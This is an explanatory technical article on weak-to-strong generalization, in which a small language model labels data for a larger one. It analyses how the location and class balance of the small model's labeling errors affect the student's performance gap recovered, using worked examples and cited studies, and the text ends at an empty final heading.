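# Where small language models err when labeling weak-to-strong datasets

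## How a small model comes to label the training data

In weak-to-strong generalization experiments, a small language model labels a dataset and a larger one trains on those labels. The experiments test how far the larger model can surpass the smaller one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for a future problem, in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The small model represents the human supervisor, and the large model represents the superhuman system.

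Some of the small model's labels are wrong, and nothing in the training data marks which ones. A larger model that learned to predict these labels perfectly would repeat the errors and be no more accurate than the small model. In practice the larger model is usually more accurate, by a margin that depends partly on the kinds of mistakes the small model makes.

### Three models and a dataset in two halves

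The procedure starts with an ordinary benchmark, a set of questions with answers treated as correct, called gold labels. Burns and colleagues split the benchmark in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the gold labels in the first half. A pretrained model has learned to predict text by training on a large corpus. Fine-tuning briefly continues that training on one narrow task, here for two passes over the data. This fine-tuned model is the weak supervisor.

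The weak supervisor then labels the second half, and its predictions are the weak labels. Researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, only on these labels. They also fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on gold labels. This copy, the strong ceiling, shows what the larger model can do with correct supervision. The researchers score all three models against gold labels on the same test set.

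The split matters because a model partly memorizes the items it trains on. If the supervisor labeled the first half, which it trained on, its labels would contain too few mistakes, and probably not the typical ones. For a similar reason, Burns and colleagues keep related items, such as those with the same question or premise, in the same half. If the first half contained a question with its right answer, the supervisor could use its memory of that answer to reject a wrong one in the second half.

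Others do not always follow this procedure exactly. OpenAI's public code, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), comes with a warning that its settings differ from the paper's, though the results are qualitatively similar with large gaps in model size and several random seeds. The code splits the data at random without grouping related items. In its original script, the student and the ceiling train on the same half, so they differ only in their labels. A later script trains each gold-label model once, on the first half, and reuses it as supervisor or ceiling, so the student and the ceiling also differ in the items they train on.

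### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues sum up a run in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 70% of the test items right, the strong student 78% and the strong ceiling 86%, the student has gained 8 of the 16 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that reproduced all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 70% and have a PGR of 0, while one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor.

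Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report all three accuracies on three of the original datasets. Their student is Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They pair it with two supervisors, the much older GPT-2 and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen-1.8B. With plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, they got these results:

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
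|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science questions) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 0.45 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 0.18 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 0.21 |

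GPT-2 is almost equally accurate on SciQ and BoolQ, yet the student recovers nearly half the gap on SciQ and almost none on BoolQ. This difference cannot be attributed to the pattern of mistakes alone, because the tasks differ in other ways. For instance, Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining data for their own large models included simple science questions like SciQ's, and the same may be true of Qwen-14B.

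PGR is also more sensitive to changes in test accuracy when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small. On SciQ, Qwen-1.8B is 9.6 points below the ceiling, so a one-point change in test accuracy moves PGR by about 0.10. For GPT-2, the gap is 28.7 points, and the same change moves PGR by less than 0.04.

Not all studies compute performance gap recovered (PGR) from accuracy. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, reran the setup using ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" item above a randomly chosen "no" item. ROC AUC does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no. A supervisor that answers "yes" too often loses accuracy but may lose no AUC, so the two versions of PGR can differ for the same label set. EleutherAI found a positive PGR on 21 datasets, after setting aside four on which all three models were nearly perfect.

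### From benchmarks to yes/no questions

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, covering subjects that include ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and converted each into a yes/no task. For multiple-choice questions, they paired the question with each candidate answer and asked whether that answer was correct. For example, "What forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides in air dissolve in rain?" paired with "acid snow" became one item, labeled "no". They aimed to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question, so a question with one right answer and three wrong ones yielded two items.

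After the conversion, the supervisor grades each answer separately, so it can accept both answers to a question or reject both. Its only possible mistakes are therefore accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Difficulty also depends on which wrong answer is kept when the others are dropped, since an item with an absurd wrong answer is easier than one with a near miss.

Some datasets originally have more than two labels. In the inference dataset ANLI, a sentence may follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. Burns and colleagues merge "neither" and "contradicts" into a single "no" class, which therefore contains two rather different kinds of item. A small model may not label both equally well.

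When one class makes up more than 55% of a dataset, they drop items from it at random until the classes are equal. The test sets are balanced too, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Balancing can affect how a supervisor's mistakes divide between the classes. But the public code does not balance BoolQ, and Lang and colleagues base their data preparation on that code, so their BoolQ figures may come from uneven classes.

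Data preparation can also introduce unintended patterns. For each question, OpenAI's code picks either the right answer or a random wrong one, with equal probability. But when the right answer to a CosmosQA question is "None of the above choices", the code always shows one of the other answers and labels it "no". That phrase therefore appears in the data only as a wrong answer, so a model could correctly reject it every time without reading the passage. The code also discards any input of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) or more, so the longest items never receive a weak label.

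Wen, Qiu and colleagues were more careful about such patterns in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They built three binary tasks: judging which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. In the coding data, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every difficulty level so that a model could not predict the label from the problem's difficulty.

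### Soft and hard labels

Burns and colleagues turn a language model into a yes/no classifier by replacing its last layer, which normally scores possible next words, with one that has two outputs. They convert the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. On the language datasets, the student trains on these probabilities, called soft labels, rather than on hard labels, which keep only the more likely class.

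With soft labels, the damage a mistake does depends on how confident the supervisor is. Suppose two items have the gold label "no", and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on one and 0.95 on the other. Both count equally as errors in an accuracy score, because "yes" has the higher probability each time, but they affect training differently. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the push on the student's output score is proportional to the difference between the label and the student's current probability of "yes". If the student starts undecided at 0.5, the label 0.55 pushes it toward "yes" with a strength of 0.05, and the label 0.95 pushes it nine times as hard, with a strength of 0.45. A hard label would push with a strength of 0.5 in both cases.

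It then matters how often a supervisor is confidently wrong. Burns and colleagues found their weak labels "typically well-calibrated", meaning that the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the labels were right. If so, about 45% of the labels with a stated probability near 0.55 are wrong, compared with about 5% of those near 0.95, and mistakes are more common on items where the supervisor is unsure.

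Burns and colleagues tried training the student only on the 5% to 20% of items in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once label accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The researchers do not single out a cause. Discarding most of the data is itself a drawback, and the confident items may also be the easy ones, which teach the student less.

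Early stopping can also depend on weak labels. Burns and colleagues stop training the student according to its accuracy on a held-out validation set that is also weakly labeled. EleutherAI does the same with ROC AUC. This fits the analogy to supervising a superhuman system, where people would have no gold labels to check against. But it favors the version of the student that agrees most with the supervisor, even where the supervisor is wrong. When Burns and colleagues instead stopped at the best gold-label accuracy, which they call cheating, PGR on the language datasets rose by about 10 percentage points.

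### Chess puzzles and reward models

Besides language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues used two other kinds of task, one of which was chess. They trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, had it label another 50,000 and tested on 5,000. The input is the list of moves that led to a position, and the answer is the best next move. The supervisor gives only its most likely move, so these are hard labels. A wrong label can be any of many wrong moves, whereas in a yes/no task it can only be the opposite of the truth.

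The remaining task was reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use reward models to train assistants like ChatGPT. The supervisor scores each reply, and the difference between the scores, converted to a number between 0 and 1, becomes a soft label. The gold label is a human preference, so some of the supervisor's "errors" are probably cases on which people would disagree.

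With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was often above 0.5 for the largest students on the language datasets. In chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modeling, it was usually around 0.1. Burns and colleagues left open why the language datasets and reward modeling differed.

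### Which models, and which mistakes

The original experiments used unreleased OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Later studies mostly use open models, with much narrower gaps between supervisor and student. EleutherAI had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 and also had Qwen-1.8B supervise Qwen-14B. In 2026 Wen and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as student because they wanted a clear gap in ability, a supervisor better than chance on all their tasks, and fine-tuning runs of under two hours. In the last two pairs, the student has about eight times as many parameters as the supervisor.

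Accuracy measures how many mistakes the supervisor makes, but not where it makes them. Imagine 1,000 yes/no items and two supervisors that each get 700 right. The first makes its 300 mistakes at random, while the second makes them on items where a wrong answer repeats a word from the question. The student can find no rule that predicts the random mistakes, and the correct labels on similar items outweigh them. The second supervisor's mistakes follow a rule, roughly "accept an answer that echoes the question", and a student that learns this rule will fit its training labels better than one that learns the truth.

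Burns and colleagues made artificial label sets with exactly the same error rate as a real weak supervisor but with the errors in different places, and the resulting performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely. They said it was still unresolved how much the errors in weak supervision matter and how different kinds of bias affect the student.

The evaluation routine in OpenAI's weak-to-strong code records the text, gold label, predicted label and probabilities for each item, so researchers could sort a supervisor's mistakes by class, length or wording without further training. Published breakdowns of this kind nevertheless seem to be scarce. Much of the evidence on where small models err comes from other tasks, and few studies have checked whether it applies to weak labels.

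## What random error means when the labeler is a fixed model

Researchers studied training on faulty labels long before the first weak-to-strong experiments, mostly by assuming that a correct label flips at random with some probability. A weak supervisor instead computes its label from the input and gets some inputs wrong. Findings about random flips therefore apply to weak labels only under certain conditions, which involve the student as much as the supervisor.

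### Three kinds of error

The label-noise literature classifies errors by how the chance of a wrong label varies between examples. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) separates uniform, class-dependent and feature-dependent noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 62 training methods, writes much the same distinctions as formulas. If y is the true label and x the input, the error rate of an example is the probability of a wrong label given y and x. This rate is constant under uniform noise, changes only with y under class-dependent noise, and changes with x under feature-dependent noise.

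Uniform noise, class-dependent error and input-dependent error can all produce the same 70% label accuracy on a balanced yes/no dataset. With uniform noise, every item has a 30% chance of a wrong label. With class-dependent error, the chance might be 50% when the true answer is "yes" and 10% when it is "no". With input-dependent error, it might be 20% for the shorter half of the items and 40% for the longer half.

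Tasks with more than two classes also require distinguishing between wrong labels, because some can be more likely than others. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which is more likely to be labeled "cat" than "fish". In a yes/no task, two error rates, one for each class, fully describe class-dependent error.

More recent work keeps these categories, usually calling them symmetric, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) criticizes the first two for ignoring the properties of individual examples, since harder or more ambiguous inputs tend to get more wrong labels. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which a doctor is more likely to misread than a clear one. Yet Song and colleagues found that most existing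 algorithms assume that errors do not depend on the input, because input-dependent errors are complex to model.

Error that depends on the input can be harmless. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove that the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels, even if the error rate varies from input to input, as long as the rate at each input is the same for both classes and below one half. If an input's true answer is "yes" and it is labeled "no" 40% of the time, "yes" is still its more common label.

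The higher the labeler's highest error rate at any input, the more closely a learner must fit the noisy labels to guarantee the same accuracy on the true ones. Menon and colleagues show that a learner's shortfall from the best classifier on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2r) times its shortfall on the noisy labels, where r is that highest error rate. The factor is 2.5 when r is 30% and 10 when r is 45%.

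### The same input always gets the same label

Suppose a labeler answers the same yes/no question 100 times. With uniform noise at a 30% rate, about 30 of the answers are wrong. A fine-tuned model with fixed weights computes the same probability every time, so either all 100 answers are wrong or none are. Its error rate on any single input is 0 or 1, and the condition that Menon and colleagues rely on fails on every input the labeler gets wrong.

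In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object to borrowing results from the label-noise literature because, when a weaker model or a simple rule supplies the labels, no outside process corrupts them, and some inputs just get the wrong label. The paper rejects class-conditional noise as a description of such labels and considers even instance-dependent noise arguably inappropriate. Burns and colleagues do call their weak supervisors' errors "instance-dependent", but they use the term to make the similar point that these errors are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

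The difference matters most when data is plentiful. If the noise is uniform and below 50%, a student could learn the true label of every kind of input from unlimited data. But when the labeler is a fixed model, the function that best fits the labels is the labeler itself, so Burns and colleagues expect that a student fitted to unlimited weak labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

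Even labelers that can vary their answers tend to repeat their mistakes. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares errors by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with uniform noise. Kim and colleagues produced ten label sets of each kind for a citation network of 2,995 papers and counted how often each paper received a wrong label. About 31% of the labels were wrong, so uniform noise should mislabel a typical paper about three times in ten, and its counts formed a bell curve. The counts for GPT-4o-mini were lopsided because it repeatedly mislabeled the same papers. Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini rather than fine-tuning a small model, so their result supports the general point but does not measure the errors of a weak supervisor.

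A weak supervisor's mistakes depend partly on chance. A different random seed or dataset split would produce a slightly different model with somewhat different mistakes. But the student trains on one supervisor's labels, and the mistakes in those labels are fixed.

A labeler's errors can be fully determined by the input and still look random to a student. Suppose a labeler answers wrongly whenever the number of letters in the input is a multiple of three. A short program could predict every error. But if the student's features capture only topic and meaning, about a third of the labels are wrong in every group of inputs it can distinguish, as with uniform noise at a 33% rate. If its features encoded the letter count, the student could learn to reproduce every mistake, given enough examples.

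Randomness in this sense depends on the learner's features and how much data it has. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a numerical example, though only for linear learners and squared error. In two scenarios, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The scenarios differ only in whether the largest part of the supervisors' error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

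The three categories still apply to a fixed model if they are defined by the share of wrong labels in a group of inputs instead of the error rate on a single input. For a given student, a supervisor's errors are uniform if that share is the same in every group the student can tell apart, class-dependent if it varies only with the true class, and input-dependent if it varies with anything else.

### Why errors might average out

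People who use weak-to-strong training hope that the supervisor's errors will cancel out. The student cannot fit every label, so for each group of similar items it learns the most common answer, which is correct if the wrong labels are a scattered minority. This argument depends on four premises, and each can fail.

One premise is that the student cannot predict the errors. If it can, training rewards it for copying them. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan give the example of a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can match all of these labels by putting its weight on those two words, and so ends up copying the rule. A student that works from sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a text means, has more trouble representing the rule and can end up more accurate than it.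 *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) states the condition in terms of the strong model's main internal features. The student does not copy errors that don't line up with those features, however closely it fits its training labels.

The argument also assumes that the right label is the majority among inputs that the student treats as similar. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan call the corresponding property expansion. Roughly, it means that inputs with wrong labels have many neighbors with right ones, so a student that gives neighbors the same answer can't copy a mistake without also getting many correctly labeled inputs wrong. They tested this on movie reviews, using the two-word rule as the labeler and paraphrases as neighbors. Among the negative reviews that the rule covered, 11% had the wrong label, and a student trained on sentence embeddings got at most 4% wrong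 in five runs. Among the positive ones, 33% had the wrong label, and the student's worst run got 35% wrong. The measured expansion was also much lower for positive reviews (0.50) than for negative ones (0.85).

This majority can disappear when errors cluster. According to *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025), harder samples tend to lie close together in a pretrained model's feature space and form "noise clusters", regions where mislabeled samples concentrate. In the middle of such a region, most of an item's neighbors can also be mislabeled, and averaging over their labels then reinforces the mistake.

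With soft labels, the student averages probabilities instead of taking the majority label, so it can answer correctly even when most labels are wrong. Suppose the true answer for a group of similar items is "no". If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on 60% of them and 0.05 on the rest, most of its labels are wrong, but the average is 0.35, and a student that fits it correctly answers "no". The student can also learn the wrong answer from labels that are 70% accurate. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on 30% of the items and 0.45 on the rest, the average is 0.60, and the student answers "yes".

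The next premise is that there is enough data. If errors are independent and occur at a 30% rate, the majority label among five similar items is wrong 16% of the time, and among 25 items less than 2% of the time. At a 45% error rate, the majority label among 25 items is still wrong about 31% of the time. With too few similar items, the student learns chance errors in the sample. More data corrects this only if the errors are unpredictable, because each additional item makes any pattern in the errors easier to learn.

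Training must stop before the student memorizes individual errors. Song and colleagues cite the finding that deep networks can fit a training set completely no matter how many of its labels are corrupted, and then perform poorly on new data. But memorizing takes time. When Kim and colleagues tracked training on a dataset of books, the loss fell quickly on correctly labeled items and stayed higher for longer on mislabeled ones. This is one reason to stop early, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) assumes early stopping in its theoretical analysis, where the teacher's only source of error is its limited capacity.

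Early stopping protects less well against errors that follow a pattern. In reward modeling, Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on gold labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had trained on each item at most once by then, so it could hardly have been memorizing individual labels. More likely, it was learning regularities in the supervisor's mistakes, which suggests that at least some of the mistakes in these real weak label sets were predictable to the student.

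### The same 3,000 errors in three places

An example shows how much the student's accuracy depends on where the supervisor's errors fall. Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 items, half with the true answer "yes" and half with "no", and gets 3,000 wrong, for an accuracy of 70%. The student has plenty of data, trains on hard labels and learns the rule that best fits them without memorizing single items. It would reach 100% accuracy with gold labels.

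If the errors are spread evenly, 30% of the labels are wrong in every group that the student can distinguish. The true rule matches 7,000 of the 10,000 labels, and no other rule that the student can learn matches more, so the student learns the true rule.

If all 3,000 errors fall in the "yes" class instead, 60% of that class's labels are wrong, leaving 8,000 "no" labels and 2,000 "yes" labels. When the mislabeled "yes" items look like the other "yes" items, "no" is the more common label in both classes. A student that answers "no" to everything then matches 8,000 labels, 1,000 more than the true rule, but is right on only half of a balanced test set, which is worse than its supervisor. The student still gives true "yes" items a 40% probability of "yes" and true "no" items a probability near zero, so lowering the cutoff from 50% to, say, 20% would restore the right answers.

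In the last case the supervisor mislabels the 3,000 longest items, half from each class. A student that can represent both the true answer and the length learns to give the true answer up to a certain length and the opposite answer beyond it. This rule matches all 10,000 labels, so the student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor.

| Where the 3,000 errors fall | Best-fitting rule | Labels it matches | Accuracy on gold labels | PGR |
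|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | The true rule | 7,000 | 100% | 1 |
| All in the "yes" class | Always "no" | 8,000 | 50% | −0.67 |
| On the 3,000 longest items | True answer if short, opposite if long | 10,000 | 70% | 0 |

The result for long items depends on what the student can represent. A logistic regression is a simple classifier that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, here the true answer and whether the item is long. It cannot learn that length reverses the answer, because length would have to change the effect of the true answer. Since the long items are balanced between the classes, it would give length no weight and learn the true rule, while a more flexible student would copy every error.

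Errors can also be predictable and still average out. If the same 3,000 errors were spread at random over the longest 7,500 items, 40% of the labels there would be wrong and the shortest 2,500 items would have no errors. Length would then help predict errors, but most labels would still be right at every length, so the student would learn the true rule. Menon and colleagues showed that this kind of input-dependent error is harmless. The premise that the student cannot predict the errors is therefore stricter than necessary. With hard labels and enough data, errors mislead the student only if it can pick out a group in which more than half of the labels are wrong.

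A real supervisor probably doesn't match any of these cases exactly, since few small models would get every long item wrong or make no mistakes in one class. Two checks can show how far the errors in a given label set are from being evenly spread, and both need gold labels.

### Counting the errors in a slice

The simpler check compares the number of errors in one slice of the data with the number expected if every item were equally likely to be mislabeled. If the overall error rate is 30%, a slice of 2,000 long items should contain about 600 errors, with a standard deviation of about 20 (the square root of 2,000 × 0.3 × 0.7). If the slice contains 760 errors, the excess of 160 is nearly eight standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

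That count would make the error rate 38% among long items and 28% among the remaining 8,000. The difference is certainly real, but on its own it would not lead a student to copy the errors, because most labels on long items are still right and the errors can average out. The useful follow-up is to look for smaller groups of long items with error rates above 50%.

Small slices provide much weaker evidence. In a slice of 50 items, we expect 15 errors with a standard deviation of about 3, so 20 errors, a 40% rate, would be unremarkable. If we test 50 slices, two or three will probably lie more than two standard deviations from the expected count by luck, even if errors are equally likely in all of them.

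A slice's error rate can also be misleading if the slice differs from the rest of the data in some other way. If the true answer is "yes" more often for long items than for others, and the supervisor labels items "no" too often, long items will have a higher error rate even if length doesn't affect the supervisor's labels. Counting errors separately for each class within the slice avoids this mistake.

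### Training a classifier to find the errors

Slice checks only cover features that somebody thought to examine. A more general check is to train a classifier to predict which weak labels differ from the gold labels, then test it on held-out items. If the errors are uniform noise, no classifier can beat chance on those items, except by luck.

ROC AUC is a better score for this test than accuracy, because guessing scores 0.5 whatever the error rate. When 30% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that always predicts "right" is 70% accurate without finding any errors. On 1,000 held-out items with 300 errors, chance moves the AUC by about 0.02, so 0.60 would be clear evidence of a pattern, but 0.52 would not.

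Kim and colleagues ran this check on GPT-4o-mini's labels. On ten datasets, they trained four kinds of neural network to detect wrong labels, using 80% of the items for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The average ROC AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.77, depending on the network. The best network used only each item's own features, ignoring the links between items, and scored 0.86 on the book dataset.

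The language model's errors also lowered accuracy on the book dataset, where about 32% of its labels were wrong. A network trained on those labels classified books with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 83.2% after training on correct labels. With the same number of uniformly random errors, accuracy was 82.4%, so the random errors averaged out almost completely, unlike the language model's.

Results from small datasets are much less reliable. One of the ten had only 191 items, which left about 19 for testing. The best network scored 0.71 on it, but that score varied by 0.15 between runs, and guessing alone would produce about that much variation.

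In these experiments, more predictable errors did not always do more harm. In another test, Kim and colleagues placed errors mostly on items about which a trained network was unsure. Of the error types they compared, these were the most closely tied to the network's uncertainty, but they did not hurt training the most. They suggest that such items lie near the boundary between classes anyway, so mislabeling them has a limited effect. Likewise, in the 10,000-item example, when the 3,000 errors are spread over the longest 7,500 items, a detector that uses only whether an item belongs to that group has a ROC AUC of 0.68, yet a student with enough data would learn the true rule.

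In weak-to-strong work, the detector should use the student's internal features and about as much data as the student will have, because the goal is to test whether that student can learn the errors. If the detector finds no pattern, a larger model, or the same model with ten times the data, still might.

Such a test would probably find that errors in real weak label sets are predictable, because Burns and colleagues reported good calibration. If half of the labels had a confidence of 0.55 and half had 0.95, a well-calibrated supervisor's confidence alone would predict its errors with a ROC AUC of about 0.77. If the student can tell from the input which items the supervisor would have low confidence on, it can also predict many of the errors.

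Good calibration also implies that labels at every confidence level are right at least half the time, which helps errors average out. But calibration is measured on average over all items with the same confidence. Among the items labeled with 90% confidence, the supervisor could be wrong on most of those that share some misleading word and right on nearly all the others.

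## Errors concentrated on one class

In a yes/no task, a well-calibrated supervisor can still mislabel true "yes" items far more often than true "no" items. The false-positive rate, r0, is the share of true "no" items that the supervisor labels "yes", and the false-negative rate, r1, is the share of true "yes" items that it labels "no". No published study appears to report the two rates separately for a weak supervisor, so the argument for such an imbalance relies on arithmetic and on measurements from other tasks.

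### How a lean moves the student's cutoff

Let p be the probability that an item's gold label is "yes", given everything the student can make out about the item. Of 100 such items, 100p are true "yes" items, and the supervisor labels a share 1 − r1 of them "yes". It also labels a share r0 of the other 100(1 − p) items "yes". The probability q that the weak label is "yes" is therefore

q = (1 − r1)p + r0(1 − p) = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1)p

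A student that fits hard labels well answers "yes" when q is above 0.5, which happens when

p > (0.5 − r0) / (1 − r0 − r1)

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) proves this formula for any two error rates that add up to less than 1, assuming that labels flip at random within each class. A weak supervisor's labels are fixed, so the formula applies only if the student cannot tell the mislabeled items in a class from the others.

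If the two rates are equal, the cutoff stays at 0.5. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) uses this to explain why uniform noise is tolerable. If r0 is 0.1 and r1 is 0.4, the cutoff rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the student answers "yes" only when the evidence for "yes" is strong.

Suppose a balanced dataset contains four groups of items that the student can tell apart:

| Group | Share of items | p | q | Answer after training on gold labels | Answer after training on weak labels |
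|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "yes" | 40% | 0.95 | 0.575 | yes | yes |
| Borderline "yes" | 10% | 0.70 | 0.45 | yes | no |
| Borderline "no" | 10% | 0.30 | 0.25 | no | no |
| Clear "no" | 40% | 0.05 | 0.125 | no | no |

The supervisor is 75% accurate, the strong ceiling 90% and the student 86%, for a PGR of 0.73. With uniform noise at 25%, the student would reach the ceiling. The student's lean toward "no" lowers its overall accuracy by only four points, but it creates a large gap between the classes. The ceiling gets 90% of each class right, while the student gets 96% of the "no" items and 76% of the "yes" items right.

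The student still labels clear cases correctly as long as the supervisor is right on more than half of each class. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan assume this in their theory. In the earlier example with all 3,000 errors in the "yes" class, the formula gives a cutoff of 1.25, which no probability can exceed, so the student always answers "no".

Even then, the student ranks the items correctly, because q still rises with p. In the setting of *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), where a classifier must tell gamma rays from other particles, class-dependent noise only makes it harder to find the right cutoff. With limited data, the ranking gets somewhat worse. In the example, q runs only from 0.1 to 0.6 as p runs from 0 to 1, so the student must detect differences half as large.

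### Soft labels can cancel the lean

The same formula covers soft labels if r0 is the average probability of "yes" that the supervisor gives to true "no" items, and r1 is the average probability of "no" that it gives to true "yes" items. Using soft labels instead of hard ones can change the result completely.

A hypothetical supervisor labels 10,000 items, half of them true "yes" items. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on 2,000 items and 0.4 on the other 8,000. Both probabilities are accurate, so the first group contains 1,800 true "yes" items and the second contains 3,200. As hard labels, these predictions miss 64% of the "yes" items and wrongly accept 4% of the "no" items. The cutoff is then 1.44, and the student always answers "no" because a probability cannot exceed 1. As soft labels, the predictions average 0.58 on true "yes" items and 0.42 on true "no" items. The miss rate and the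 false-accept rate are then both 0.42, and the cutoff is exactly 0.5.

This holds for any supervisor whose average probability of "yes" on a balanced dataset is 0.5. Burns and colleagues trained on soft labels in their language experiments and found the supervisors mostly well calibrated, so their students were probably protected from much of this effect. Students lose that protection when a study keeps only the more likely class, or when the supervisor is overconfident and its soft labels are close to hard ones.

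### Why standard datasets can hide a lean

On a balanced test set, a supervisor's accuracy depends only on the sum of the two classes' error rates. The pairs (0.1, 0.4), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.1) all give 75% accuracy, but the student's cutoffs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.

Balancing the training data also removes one likely cause of bias toward one class. A supervisor fine-tuned mostly on "no" items learns to favor "no" when it is uncertain. Burns and colleagues balance their datasets, so their results may understate this bias in tasks where the classes are naturally uneven.

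ROC AUC does not detect a student's lean toward one class. In the example with four groups, the student ranks the groups in the same order as the ceiling does, so the two have the same AUC even though their accuracies differ by four points. Comparing a student's accuracy with its AUC would therefore distinguish a misplaced cutoff from worse ranking. EleutherAI reports its weak-to-strong results in AUC, so they cannot show whether the students' cutoffs had moved.

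Whether errors concentrate on one class also depends on how researchers turn questions into yes/no items. Burns et al. and *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) both have the supervisor judge each answer separately, so it can reject both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 and the wrong one 0.20. It prefers the right answer, but its hard labels reject both. Making it choose between the two would remove this bias toward "no", because a general reluctance to say "yes" lowers both scores.

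Reward modeling compares two replies, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. Swapping the replies turns a label of 0.7 into 0.3. If the order of the replies is random, the supervisor should be wrong about equally often in both classes. Its errors may still depend on some other feature of the replies, but class-dependent error is unlikely to explain the low PGR in reward modeling.

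### What the measurements show

The closest thing to a per-class measurement in weak-to-strong work is for a rule rather than a small model. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan studied a two-word sentiment rule that was wrong three times as often on positive reviews as on negative ones, which would put the cutoff for "positive" at about 0.70. The student's worst results were also on positive reviews, as the formula predicts, but other differences between the classes could produce the same pattern.

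Burns and colleagues offer an indirect hint that real supervisors' errors may concentrate on one class. Their best method on the language datasets adds a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions. They set the cutoff for a "yes" so that exactly half of each batch is above it. This balancing made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few settings, possibly because the student's predictions there leaned toward one class. Burns and colleagues did not report error rates by class, so any such lean could have come from the weak labels or from the student's own training.

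Outside weak-to-strong work, *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports results separately for each class. The model had to decide which papers to include in a literature review. Before fine-tuning, it rejected only 6% of the 8,243 irrelevant papers. After fine-tuning, it rejected 86% of them and accepted 91% of the relevant ones (r0 = 0.14, r1 = 0.09), so fine-tuning removed most of its very strong lean toward "include". But the model was large, and a small supervisor might behave differently.

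Two studies of image classifiers found that a model's labels can be spread less evenly across classes than the true labels. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) examined FixMatch, a method in which a classifier learns from a few labeled images and then from its own guesses on unlabeled ones. Even with four labeled images for each of ten classes and a balanced set of unlabeled images, the guesses heavily favored some classes throughout training, which the paper attributes to similarities between classes. *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) found that a classifier's guesses can also exaggerate an imbalance already in the data. In both studies the classifier trains on its own labels, which can amplify an initial bias. A weak supervisor labels the data only once, so its bias may be smaller.

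### Keeping the natural class proportions

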